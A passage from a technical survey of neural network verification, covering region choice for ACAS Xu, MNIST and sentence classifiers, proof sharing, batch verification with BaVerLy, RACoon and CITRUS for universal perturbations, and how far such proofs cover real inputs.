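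The other four clusters had counterexamples on the slices. In some of them, the network's output was a strong left turn where the cluster's label was strong right. The experts accepted these as valid but considered them border cases of little importance.

A later white paper, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), reports larger totals, with 125 regions that are safe against every wrong label and 52 that are safe against some. It does not give the number of regions tried, so its success rate cannot be compared with the preprint's. If all 177 regions came from the same 7,100 clusters, they would represent 2.5% of the clusters.

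On MNIST, Gopinath and colleagues checked the ten densest clusters, each against nine wrong labels. They found counterexamples in 88 of the 90 cases. The two exceptions came from the two densest clusters, each checked against the label with the lowest score at its centroid. The counterexamples included images of a 1 that the network labelled 8, 4 or 3.

Gopinath and colleagues inspected the images by eye, which matters because the hypothesis is harder to defend for images. They measured distance between images in L1, which allows large changes to a few pixels. A radius of 30, for example, would let a perturbation turn 30 pixels from black to white, enough to add a short stroke to a digit, so some images in the region could deserve a different label.

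### What the ACAS Xu proofs establish

Păsăreanu and colleagues report that they created the 2,662,704 ACAS Xu inputs by forming every combination of values that experts had listed as important for each of the five input variables. They used the network's own answers as the labels, so the labels were not independent of the network. They add that the labels "were verified", but give no details of how.

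This makes the argument partly circular. A proof shows that the network gives the same answer throughout a region as it gave at the sampled points. If the network had learned the same wrong advisory for all of those points, DeepSafe would group them and could prove the region "safe". The labels therefore need an independent check. In the preprint, Gopinath and colleagues report that domain experts confirmed the 18 safe regions, which is some evidence that the advisories were right. They also acknowledge that a cluster and the network can agree on a wrong label when the data are not representative.

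The inputs lie on a grid, so the densest clusters tend to be where the experts chose values closest together. These may be the most important situations, but aircraft do not necessarily encounter them most often.

Another problem is that the ACAS Xu regions in the preprint are smaller than the clusters they represent. Gopinath and colleagues formed the clusters with L2 distance, but Reluplex can handle only linear and piecewise-linear constraints. L1 distance is piecewise linear and L2 distance is not, so they checked an L1 ball with the same radius. They justify this by stating that L1 distance is never greater than L2 distance. They have the inequality backwards, but their conclusion is correct. L1 distance is never smaller than L2 distance, so every input in the L1 ball is also in the L2 ball.

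But it fills very little of it. In five dimensions, the volumes are

L1 ball: (2r)^5/5! ≈ 0.27r^5

L2 ball: 8π²r^5/15 ≈ 5.26r^5

so the checked region is about 5% of the L2 ball. The two balls reach equally far when only one input changes. When all five change by the same amount, the L1 ball allows a change of 0.2r in each and the L2 ball about 0.45r. Many of the inputs that define a cluster are probably outside the region that the proof covers, since a point at L2 distance r in a random direction has an average L1 distance of nearly 1.9r.

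A counterexample in the smaller ball is also a counterexample for the whole cluster, but a proof covers only the smaller ball, so anyone who uses such a proof has to state the L1 condition. Păsăreanu and colleagues state it in an example where they proved that the network's output is "clear of conflict" for every input within L1 distance 0.28 of the centroid, which is (0.19, 0.31, 0.28, 0.33, 0.33) in rescaled units. They use statements of this form as contracts in proofs about larger systems.

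### Boxes around variants of a sentence

Choosing a region is harder for text than for images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but changing a sentence means replacing letters or words. A sentence classifier usually begins with an embedding, a function that turns each sentence into a vector (a list of numbers). A smaller network then classifies the vector, and verifiers can analyse that network. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have nearby vectors.

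Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied two classifiers of this kind, intended as filters in front of a chatbot. One, which uses the R-U-A-Robot dataset, detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so that the system can disclose that it is one. The other detects medical questions, so that the chatbot does not give medical advice. Each classifier takes vectors of 30 numbers and has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

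Casadio and colleagues first tried regions similar to DeepSafe's. They used k-means to divide the positive sentences (those the filter should catch) into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each. They could verify at most 1.33% of the boxes for R-U-A-Robot and 4.08% for the medical data. Training the networks to resist attacks within these boxes raised the best result only to 6%.

The way the boxes were drawn may have caused some of these failures. If a box contained a negative sentence, Casadio and colleagues moved one side of the box just far enough to exclude it. Slight variants of that sentence could remain inside. A network that correctly classifies those variants as negative fails the check, because the check requires a positive answer everywhere in the box.

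They had more success with a box around the variants of a single sentence:

1. Generate variants of the sentence. Some contain typing errors, such as "Are you a rboot?", and others repeat, delete or reorder words. Language models supply paraphrases.
2. Compute the vectors of the original sentence and its variants.
3. Rotate the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the vectors vary most.
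4. Take the smallest box that contains all the vectors, from the lowest to the highest value on each axis.
5. Check whether the classifier gives the positive label to every point in the box.

The rotation makes the box tighter. The smallest upright box around the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is a square with an area of 1. If one axis runs through both points, the box shrinks to a line with no area.

The tightest convex region is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the points. Casadio and colleagues rejected it because the time needed to compute it grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions. For 17 points in 30 dimensions, p^(m/2) is about 3 × 10^18. But this growth comes from finding the hull's faces, and a star set can describe the hull without them, as all weighted averages of the 17 points. A verifier based on star sets could therefore use the hull in principle.

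The next table compares the regions for networks with ordinary training. "Proved" is the share of regions that ERAN, an incomplete verifier, could prove. "Coverage" is the share of newly generated variants of positive sentences whose vectors lie in at least one region, whether or not ERAN proved it.

| Region | Proved, R-U-A-Robot | Coverage, R-U-A-Robot | Proved, medical | Coverage, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
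| Ball of radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Ball of radius 0.05 around each sentence | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around the variants of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around all positive sentences, reduced to exclude negative ones | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

The balls are L-infinity balls, and the boxes in the third row use word changes for R-U-A-Robot and paraphrases for the medical data.

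The smallest balls are easy to verify but contain very few new variants, only 10 of 11,209 on the medical data. Balls of radius 0.05 contain far more, but ERAN can verify few of these balls. On R-U-A-Robot, the boxes around variants have about the same average volume as the larger balls, yet they contain more new variants and are verified more often, so a region's shape matters as well as its size.

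Using a complete verifier and training against attacks within the boxes both considerably increase the share of boxes verified. Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, verified 11.69% of the R-U-A-Robot boxes and 61.57% of the medical ones before this training, and 45.12% and 82.24% after it. α,β-CROWN verified 88.41% of the medical boxes.

CORA can start from either zonotopes or boxes. It proved 55.73% of the same medical regions when they were represented as zonotopes and 29.10% when represented as boxes. Zonotopes enclose the sentences more tightly, so they contain fewer irrelevant vectors that can cause a proof to fail.

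A higher proof rate does not always mean a better filter. All the boxes belong to the positive class, so a network that labelled every sentence positive would pass every check. A later R-U-A-Robot experiment, with a mixture of typing errors, word changes and paraphrases, showed signs of a shift towards labelling more sentences positive. Training against attacks raised the share of proved boxes from 2.56% to 15.92% and the share of relevant questions caught from 91.29% to 98.63%, but the share of flagged sentences that were relevant fell from 95.68% to 84.97%.

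### The gap between vectors and sentences

A proof about a box covers every vector in it, but most of those vectors do not correspond to any sentence. The vector for a user's next paraphrase may also fall outside every box. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. The coverage figures are meant to measure part of it, but they need careful interpretation.

The 47.67% coverage for R-U-A-Robot includes boxes that no verifier could prove. The single large box has higher coverage, at 50.91%, but ERAN could not prove it. In the later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only variants inside boxes that Marabou had proved. The best results were 21.65% for R-U-A-Robot and 70.6% for the medical data.

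Even these figures may overstate how many new sentences the proofs cover. In the later experiment, the paper uses the same notation for the variants that define the boxes and the variants it counts inside them. If they are the same sentences, every proved box contains its own variants by construction, and coverage should be close to the share of boxes proved. On the medical data, one network had 70.61% of its boxes proved and a coverage of 70.05%. Even if the two sets differ, all the variants come from sentences in the dataset, so a test with questions that new users wrote independently would be more informative.

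A proved box can also contain the vectors of sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues searched for such cases by generating variants of negative sentences. At worst, 3 of the 3,400 R-U-A-Robot boxes (0.09%) were proved and contained one of these variants. Marabou had proved only about 744 of the boxes in that experiment, so the rate among proved boxes was about 0.4%. One of the variants was "You a chump", generated from "Are you a chump?". The medical boxes contained no such variants.

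However, this test cannot detect every mislabelled sentence, because it counts only variants of negative sentences. A paraphrase of a positive sentence can also change its meaning. For example, a language model rephrased one user's question about whether they were chatting to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about whether the other party is human.

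To find out how common such changes are, Casadio and colleagues had two people examine 290 pairs of sentences and variants. For R-U-A-Robot, the annotators judged the positive label wrong for 20% and 24% of the language model's paraphrases. For typing errors and word changes, their figures were about 1% and 5%. Agreement on individual sentences was poor, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that the correct label is often unclear even to people.

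At an error rate of 20%, a box built from five paraphrases would have a 67% chance of including at least one with the wrong label if the errors were independent. The verifier would then check whether the network makes that mistake consistently.

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad variants by keeping only those whose vectors were similar enough to the original's. For R-U-A-Robot, this raised the share of proved boxes from 15.92% to 21.89%. But similarity in meaning does not guarantee the same label. Both annotators judged that one paraphrase of a question about computers and emotions was close in meaning to the original but should no longer have the positive label.

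The harm from such errors depends on what the filter does. If a box for questions about whether the chatbot is a machine also contains an unrelated sentence, the chatbot unnecessarily discloses that it is one. If a box for harmless sentences contains a dangerous one, the filter is certain to let it through.

The annual verification competition now includes safeNLP, a benchmark based on this work. It has two classifiers and 1,080 boxes in 30 dimensions, and each verifier has 20 seconds per box, according to Kaulen and colleagues. A good score shows that a verifier can quickly determine whether a classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box. The benchmark does not test whether the variants preserve meaning, so a good score is not evidence that the boxes contain the right sentences.

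### Regions defined by active neurons

Inputs that share a label may not fit well into simple shapes like balls and boxes. As a workaround, Gopinath and colleagues recommend clustering on the more abstract features that a network computes in its later layers when clustering the inputs leaves many of them on their own. A related approach defines the region itself by the network's internal computations.

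*Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) defines an activation pattern as a record of which neurons are on and which are off for a given input. A partial pattern fixes only some neurons, and the region consists of every input that matches it. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), Geng, Le and colleagues proposed using such patterns because they found that the balls that verifiers could prove robust were too small to contain other test inputs. They obtain the patterns from data with a simple statistical method. For example, one could record which neurons are on for nearly all training images of a 7.

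The example network from earlier sections shows how a pattern can help. Its two hidden neurons are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its margin is h1 − h2 − 0.5. The network is not robust on the rectangle with x1 between 0.3 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1, since at (1, 0) both neurons output 1 and the margin is −0.5.

If we keep only the inputs for which the second neuron is off, meaning x1 is at most x2, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5. This is at least 2x1 − 0.5, and therefore at least 0.1. The proof covers inputs as far away as (1, 1), although no ball around (0.5, 0.5) of radius 0.25 or more is robust. The proof is also easy, because fixing the second neuron makes the network linear on this region.

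The network computes its activations whenever it runs, so checking whether a new input matches a pattern takes almost no extra computation. But a person cannot easily tell which inputs a pattern includes. An image of random noise might activate the same neurons as a handwritten 7, and a proof would then guarantee that the network labels the noise a 7. This makes it harder to check that all inputs in the region should have the same label than it is for a small ball. Retraining the network also changes which inputs match, so the same pattern cannot be used as a fixed requirement across versions of a network.

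The choice of neurons determines the size of the region. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for patterns that fix as few neurons as possible. It cites ACAS Xu as an example of a system whose input distribution is too complicated for anyone to define suitable regions by hand. Fixing fewer neurons lets more inputs match the pattern, but it can leave more unstable neurons for the verifier to split, and the larger region is more likely to contain a counterexample.

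## Verifying many inputs together

To measure certified accuracy, a verifier has to check thousands of regions, one around each test image. The methods described so far treat each region as a new problem. Two lines of research handle many inputs together. One speeds up local robustness checks by sharing work between them. The other instead proves a bound on how many inputs the network can misclassify when the same perturbation is added to all of them.

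### Reusing a proof from a middle layer

The later layers of a network depend on the input only through the values they receive from the middle layers. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, use this to avoid repeating work. They take a box of values at a middle layer, called a template, and prove that the remaining layers give every point in it the right label. If another input region's values at that layer all lie inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

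In the example network, the middle layer consists of h1 and h2, and the only remaining step is to compute m = h1 − h2 − 0.5. For the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), h1 lies in [0.8, 1.2] and h2 in [0, 0.2], so m is at least 0.1. This leaves some slack, so a verifier can widen this box of values to [0.75, 2] for h1 and still prove that m is at least 0.05. The ball of radius 0.1 around (0.8, 0.8) does not overlap the first ball, but its h1 values lie in [1.4, 1.8] and its h2 values in [0, 0.2]. Both ranges are inside the widened box, so the same proof covers the second ball.

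The method is sound. It also proves everything it could prove without templates, because a verifier that finds no match continues through the remaining layers. Templates are boxes because checking whether one box contains another takes only two comparisons per neuron, while the same check for general zonotopes is usually too slow.

Most of the experiments reuse proofs between many perturbations of the same image. For example, a patch of 2 by 2 pixels can occupy 729 positions on an MNIST image, and each position needs its own proof. Fischer and colleagues built a template from the largest L-infinity ball around the image that they could verify. The patch regions are not inside this ball, since a patch can turn four pixels from black to white. But in a seven-layer network, 94.1% of the regions matched a template at the second or third layer, and the average time per image fell from 2.14 to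 1.11 seconds. Across four networks, verification for patches sped up by a factor of 1.2 to 2. For rotations combined with small changes in contrast and brightness, the factor was 1.6 to 2.9.

Regions match more often in later layers, but a later match saves less work. If every layer takes the same work, a template at layer k of L saves at most ρ(L − k)/L of the total, where ρ is the share of regions that match. At the second of the seven layers, 85.6% of the patches matched, which limits the saving to 61% and the speed-up to a factor of about 2.6. The measured speed-up was 1.83, since building templates and checking for matches also take time.

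Reusing proofs between different images is less effective. Fischer and colleagues verified balls around training images in advance, clustered the resulting middle-layer regions, and drew a box around each cluster. They checked these boxes, or templates, with an exact verifier and merged them where the merged box still passed. With up to 25 templates per digit and layer, 60.6% of the balls around test images matched a template at ε = 0.05, but the time for the whole test set fell only from 292 to 241 seconds because the templates were at the third and fourth of five layers. More precise templates, with extra linear constraints to cut off counterexamples, matched 65.2% of the balls but took longer to check, so the total time was slightly longer.

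Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen point out that preparing such templates takes several hours. The templates save 51 seconds per 10,000 images, so each hour of preparation is recovered only after about 700,000 images.

### When templates slow verification down

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, tested templates on the harder task of proving that changing any three pixels by any amount leaves the label the same. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels. The verifiers therefore check larger sets, because a proof for one covers every set of three inside it, but this still produced up to 75,000 regions per image. Templates at two fixed layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast for some networks and up to 14% slower for others.

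Much of the difference comes from unstable neurons. A neuron that is unstable in some region is also unstable in any template that contains the region. A template that covers many regions therefore includes all of their unstable neurons, and if these differ from region to region, the template becomes too loose to verify. Das and colleagues measured how many neurons were stable in most of the regions at once. A low number usually meant few matches, but two CIFAR-10 networks had many such neurons in their early layers and still produced few matches there.

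The tool FastCert tests templates on 200 sample regions per image and uses them only at layers where the match rate is high enough to save time overall. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed strategy. When templates never match, testing them only adds time. In one such case, the fixed strategy ran at 0.88 times the speed of ordinary verification and FastCert at 0.96 times.

### BaVerLy: joint proofs for batches of similar inputs

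Shared certificates speed up incomplete verifiers, which leave some inputs undecided. BaVerLy, the verifier that Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen developed, is complete. For a set of inputs with the same label, it works as follows:

1. Run every input through the network and record which neurons are on. Arrange the inputs in a tree so that those whose patterns differ in the fewest neurons are close together.
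2. Take a small batch of similar inputs from the tree.
3. For each ball in the batch, separately compute limits on the neurons up to a chosen middle layer.
4. From that layer onwards, verify all the balls together as one mixed-integer problem.
5. If the solver finds no counterexample, every ball in the batch is robust. If it finds one, identify the ball it belongs to, verify that ball separately, and continue with the others.

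The method compares activation patterns because a neuron that is on for one input and off for another must be unstable in any region that contains both. Grouping images by how similar they look made verification about 13% slower on average.

Step 4 has to combine the balls without adding values that none of them produces. In the example network, the ball of radius 0.1 around (1, 0.5) gives h1 in [1.3, 1.7] and h2 in [0.3, 0.7], so m is at least 0.1, as it is for the ball around (0.5, 0.5). But the smallest box around both sets of values also contains h1 = 0.8 with h2 = 0.7, a pair that neither ball can produce and for which m is −0.4. BaVerLy avoids this by giving each ball a binary variable. Exactly one variable must equal 1, and the middle-layer values must lie in the box of that variable's ball. In a counterexample, the variable that equals 1 identifies the suspect.

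A suspect can still be robust, because the limits from step 3 are loose and the counterexample starts from middle-layer values that the ball may not produce. The separate check covers the whole network and gives the final answer. In a sample of MNIST networks, at least half of the suspects were not robust. Suspects also tended to have smaller margins at the centre of the ball.

### Why merging at the input layer fails

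Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen also tested a simpler method, which draws one box around several balls at the input layer and verifies that box. They ran it on 100 images of a zero at ε = 0.05, with a limit of 10 hours. The verifier got through about 75 images and proved at most two balls robust. BaVerLy reached a result for all 98 correctly labelled images in 1.36 hours and found 95 of them robust.

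MNIST test images are at least 0.33 apart, so a box around two of them is much larger than two balls of radius 0.05. Within the box, each pixel can independently take either image's value or any value in between. Most of the resulting images resemble neither original. They make more neurons unstable, and the network may actually misclassify some that lie in neither ball. In deeper layers, images with the same label tend to produce more similar values, so merging there adds less extra space.

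However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the layer, because the simpler version also used a bounding box instead of the exact union and could not remove a suspect from a batch.

### How much time BaVerLy saves

Larger batches save more work when the joint proof succeeds, but they loosen the bounds in later layers. BaVerLy learns a suitable size as it runs. It estimates how many balls per second it verifies at each batch size, usually chooses a size with a high estimate, and sometimes tries another. On three MNIST networks, this was between 1.5 and 4.5 times as fast as choosing sizes at random. Those tests used a radius of only 0.00001, at which similar inputs are unusually easy to verify together.

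The main experiments compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which checks balls one at a time. For each network, the table gives total times for four sets of 100 images, each set from a single class.

| Network | ReLU neurons | ε | One at a time (hours) | BaVerLy (hours) | Speed-up per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, medium convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 118.3 | 41.9 | 2.6–3.4 |
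| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.05 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.4–2.4 |
| MNIST, five layers of 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 57.2 | 22.6 | 1.5–4.1 |
| MNIST, six layers of 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 74.8 | 32.5 | 1.7–2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, medium convolutional | 7,144 | 0.001 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.8–2.4 |

The average speed-up was 2.3x. The largest, 4.1x, was for images of the digit 1 on the five-layer network, where the time fell from about 24 hours to 6. When the 100 images came from all ten classes, each class had only about ten images to group, and the speed-ups were between 1.4x and 2.6x.

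The CIFAR-10 radius is only about a quarter of one brightness step. The comparison also leaves out faster complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, so it does not show whether batching would save as much time with them.

The speed-ups of BaVerLy and shared certificates are not directly comparable either, because their baselines differ. Fischer and colleagues verified the entire MNIST test set in about four minutes, while BaVerLy took nearly five hours for 100 mixed images on a network of similar size. BaVerLy is slower but gives definite answers. On the small convolutional network at ε = 0.1, it found that 69 of 88 correctly labelled images were robust, while a zonotope verifier of the kind that shared certificates accelerate could prove only 56 robust.

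Neither method changes what is proved: 100 images still yield 100 separate guarantees, and none for the next image.

### One perturbation for every input

Local robustness assumes an adversary who can choose a new perturbation for each input, such as someone who sees each image before altering it. But someone who puts a sticker on a camera lens has to choose one change for every image the camera takes. A faulty sensor that distorts every reading in the same way poses a similar problem without an adversary. A universal perturbation is a simple model of both the sticker and the faulty sensor.

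For k inputs x_1, …, x_k, let m_i be the smallest of input i's margins against the wrong labels. The worst-case error is the largest share of the inputs that a single perturbation d can make fail:

worst-case error = max over all d of size at most ε of (number of i with m_i(x_i + d) ≤ 0)/k.

Separate local checks let each input have its own worst d. The share of inputs that are not locally robust is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case error, but it can be much too high. The two are equal when k = 1.

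Two inputs to the example network show the difference at ε = 0.3. At (0.5, 0.5), m is 0.5. At (0.5, 0), both hidden neurons output 0.5, so m is −0.5 and the network predicts the rival label. Suppose that label is correct for the second input, so its margin is −m = 0.5.

Each input can be flipped on its own. Lowering x2 by 0.3 moves the first input to (0.5, 0.2), where m = −0.1. Raising x2 by 0.3 moves the second to (0.5, 0.3), where m = 0.1. Since neither input is locally robust, even exact separate checks certify neither, so they cannot rule out that both fail together.

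But no shared perturbation flips both, because the first input fails only if x2 falls by at least 0.2, and the second only if x2 rises by at least 0.25. The worst-case error is therefore 50%, not 100%. An adversary with two perturbations could make both inputs fail if it could see the input before choosing which perturbation to apply.

### How a relational verifier proves it

A relational property is one that involves several runs of the same network. To prove one, a verifier has to keep track of how the runs depend on each other. For the two inputs above, linear relaxation gives these bounds in terms of the shared perturbation (d1, d2):

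first margin ≥ 0.2 + 0.5d1 + 1.5d2

second margin ≥ 0.45 + 0.08d1 − 1.92d2

Within the permitted box, the first bound can fall to −0.4 and the second to −0.15, so neither bound alone proves that its margin is positive. Their sum is 0.65 + 0.58d1 − 0.42d2, which is never below 0.35 because the two d2 terms largely cancel. The two margins therefore add up to at least 0.35, so at least one of them is positive at every point in the box.

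Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, automate this argument in a verifier called RACoon. It replaces the plain sum with a weighted average, using weights λ_i that add up to 1. For an L-infinity limit, the smallest value of the average is

Σ_i λ_i a_i − ε Σ_j |Σ_i λ_i L_ij|,

where a_i is the bound for input i when d = 0 and L_ij is its coefficient for d_j. If the result is positive, no shared perturbation makes all these inputs fail. In the example, equal weights give 0.175, and the best weights, about 0.56 and 0.44, give 0.215.

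RACoon uses gradient ascent to tune the weights together with the slopes of the ReLU lower lines in every run. Tuning each run separately would give the best bound for each input alone, but those slopes may not give the best bound for the combination.

With k inputs, there are too many possible groups to examine. RACoon first removes every input that a separate check proves robust, since no perturbation within the limit can make it fail. It then tunes the bounds for small groups of the inputs that came closest to passing. Finally, a mixed-integer solver uses all the bounds to compute an upper limit on how many inputs can fail under one perturbation. RACoon needs binary variables only for the output labels, whereas an exact encoding could need one for every ReLU neuron in every run.

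### Gains over separate verification

Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on 14 combinations of network and radius. They drew 20 random images at a time for MNIST and 10 for CIFAR-10, and repeated each test ten times. The table shows the average certified worst-case accuracy (100% minus the limit on the worst-case error) for a selection of networks. The method of Zeng and colleagues (2023) accounts for the shared perturbation at the input but computes the bounds for each run separately.

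| Network and training | ε | Separate checks | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, standard | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, small, interval training | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified training | 0.20 | 81.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial training | 3/255 | 21.0% | 26.0% | 29.0% |
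| CIFAR-10, small, interval training | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, medium, interval training | 3/255 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |

In all 14 tests, RACoon's figures were 6 to 25 percentage points higher than those from separate checks. It took less than 8 seconds for 20 MNIST images and less than 12 seconds for 10 CIFAR-10 images.

Part of the gain comes from tuning alone, because the separate checks in this comparison used fixed slopes. In a smaller experiment that controls for this, Banerjee and Singh compared separately tuned bounds with jointly tuned bounds for pairs of images on four networks. In all four cases, the joint bounds proved that no shared perturbation changes the classification of both images, but the separately tuned bounds did not, even when a linear program combined them.

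RACoon can also prove an upper bound on the number of errors in a string of digits. For one network reading 20 images of binary digits, all altered by the same perturbation of up to 0.3, checking each image separately proved that at most 12 digits would be misread, while RACoon proved that at most 3 would be. A device that reads account numbers through a dirty scanner would need this kind of bound, although a bound of 3 doesn't guarantee that the whole number is read correctly.

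RACoon is incomplete, so the true worst-case accuracy may be higher than these figures. Banerjee and Singh suggest adding case splitting in future work. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) targets a different relational property, global robustness, which compares the network's outputs on pairs of nearby inputs instead of adding one change to a fixed set of inputs.

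### Training against universal perturbations

Ordinary certified training prepares a network for an adversary who tailors each perturbation. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, argue that this is unnecessarily strict when the adversary has only one perturbation. Their method, CITRUS, trains each image on perturbations that fool the other images in its batch:

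1. For every image in the batch, run an attack to find a damaging perturbation.
2. Add each of these perturbations to every image except the one it was made for.
3. Draw a small box around each altered image, compute the interval loss on it, and train on the sum.

Any perturbation that makes the network misclassify two images is also one that makes it misclassify the second, so training the first image on the second's perturbations should cover it. Perturbations that cause an error on only one image add nothing to the loss unless they also harm the classification of others. In the two-input example, the perturbation that flips (0.5, 0) moves (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.8) and raises its margin from 0.5 to 0.8. CITRUS would therefore change this network little, whereas ordinary certified training would penalise it for both inputs.

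Xu and Singh prove that the ideal form of this loss is an upper limit on the loss from the worst universal perturbation, if that perturbation fools the network on at least two inputs. In practice, an attack supplies only one perturbation per image, so the training loss comes with no guarantee. The certificates again come from a separate verifier.

CITRUS networks were up to 10.3 percentage points more accurate on unaltered images than networks from existing certified training. CITRUS also reached a certified worst-case accuracy of 35.62%, compared with 1.51% for adversarial training against universal perturbations, which offers no certificates. The 1.51% may only mean that adversarially trained networks are hard to certify. CITRUS networks may remain vulnerable to perturbations tailored to a single image, because the training deliberately leaves these out.

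### From k inputs to the distribution they came from

A worst-case error for 10 or 20 images supports a claim about other images only if those 10 or 20 are a random sample, so a set chosen for similarity, such as one of BaVerLy's batches, is unsuitable. Banerjee and Singh use a theorem by Zeng and colleagues to generalize from the sample to other images.

Suppose some universal perturbation makes the network fail on a share p of the whole distribution. On a random sample of inputs, it fails on a share p on average. The worst perturbation for that particular sample causes at least as many failures, so the average worst-case error over many samples is at least p. A certified upper bound on the samples' worst-case error, plus an allowance for unlucky sampling, is therefore also an upper bound on p.

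For the medium CIFAR-10 network in the table, the certified limit was 29%, averaged over ten samples of ten images. If all 100 images are independent draws, replacing one of them changes the average worst-case error by at most one percentage point. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a margin for sampling error of about 12 points at 95% confidence. The network's accuracy on the whole distribution would therefore be at least about 59% under any single perturbation within the radius, compared with 71% on the samples.

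Small samples make this limit pessimistic. With one image per sample, the worst-case error is the same as the local one, because the perturbation only has to fool that image. As samples grow, a perturbation has to fool more images at once, so the average worst-case error can only stay the same or fall. Banerjee and Singh tested RACoon on up to 50 MNIST images and 25 CIFAR-10 images at a time, and it still finished in less than 25 seconds.

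## What verified inputs do and do not show about a whole system

A proof that a network is robust in the ball around every image in a test set is not enough to show that the car containing the network is safe. The images that the car encounters must also fall inside verified regions, and those regions must include the disturbances that actually occur. The verified labels must be correct, and the network must keep giving correct answers for hours at a time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) write in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that nobody yet knows how to turn partial guarantees about a network into strong guarantees about the system that contains it.

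### How many real inputs the proofs cover

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen found that the closest two MNIST test images are 0.33 apart in L-infinity distance, so balls of radius 0.1 around the test images do not overlap. Each ball is a box with sides of at most 0.2, so it fills at most 0.2^784, or about 10^−548, of the cube that contains all possible images. Even 60,000 such balls, one for each training image, fill at most about 10^−543 of the cube.

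Volume is arguably the wrong measure, because almost every point in the cube looks like random static, which no scanner will produce. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the cube, so a tiny verified volume could in principle contain nearly all of them.

This reply helps only if new digits fall inside the verified balls, and at this radius they almost never do. If we draw balls of radius 0.1 around 5,000 of the test images and treat the other 5,000 as new inputs, none of the new inputs falls in a ball. Assuming the images are independent draws from one source, we can be 95% confident that the chance of the next digit falling in a ball is below 0.06%.

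Larger balls do not solve the problem. For most test images, the nearest neighbour is much further away than 0.33, and at a radius of 0.5 a uniformly grey image lies in every ball. A ball large enough to contain other people's handwriting is therefore likely to contain images that should not have its label.

Another option is to describe realistic images with a generative model. One benchmark in the 2025 verification competition, described by Kaulen and colleagues, joins an image generator to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. The combined network's inputs are the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A proof over a box in these five dimensions covers every image that the generator produces from inputs in that box. The proof applies to a real camera only if the generator can produce the images that the camera will capture.

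Full coverage is more realistic when the network has few inputs. Another competition benchmark, cersyve, has nine control tasks whose states consist of two to six numbers. The verifier has to prove the benchmark's properties over the entire bounded state space, so no gaps remain between regions. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

### Robustness at every input

Global robustness is a property of all inputs, including those that nobody has collected. In its simplest form, it requires the network to give the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other. No useful classifier can satisfy this, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together. In the example network, whose margin is m = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5, the inputs (0.5, 0.26) and (0.5, 0.24) are 0.02 apart. Their margins are 0.02 and −0.02, so the network gives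 them different labels.

A more useful version applies only to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. If confidence is the gap between the two highest scores, the requirement for a threshold κ is:

for every x with confidence above κ, every x' within ε of x receives the same label as x.

The example network satisfies this with κ = 2ε. Whichever neurons are on, the absolute values of the coefficients of x1 and x2 in the margin add up to at most 2, so a perturbation of at most ε changes the margin by at most 2ε. At ε = 0.2, every input with a confidence above 0.4 is robust, so (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.5, needs no separate proof.

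Inputs below the confidence threshold have no guarantee, so the system needs another way to handle them, such as alerting a driver. For some networks, the threshold would have to be too high to be useful. For example, the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked was 97.6% confident on average when it misclassified altered images. Nearly all of these images are within ε of an original that the network labels differently, so the threshold would have to be higher than the network's confidence on any of those images.

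Proving global robustness is also harder than proving local robustness. A global verifier has to compare two runs of the network over the whole input space, where far more neurons are unstable than in a small ball around one input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen report that local verifiers can handle larger networks than global verifiers can.

Networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs change, such as SortNet and the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, avoid this search. In SortNet, any input with a confidence above 2ε is robust, so one run of the network can certify a new input. But many inputs may fall below the threshold, and LipNeXt's certified accuracy on ImageNet is only 22.4% at an L2 radius of 1.

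### Disturbances that actually occur

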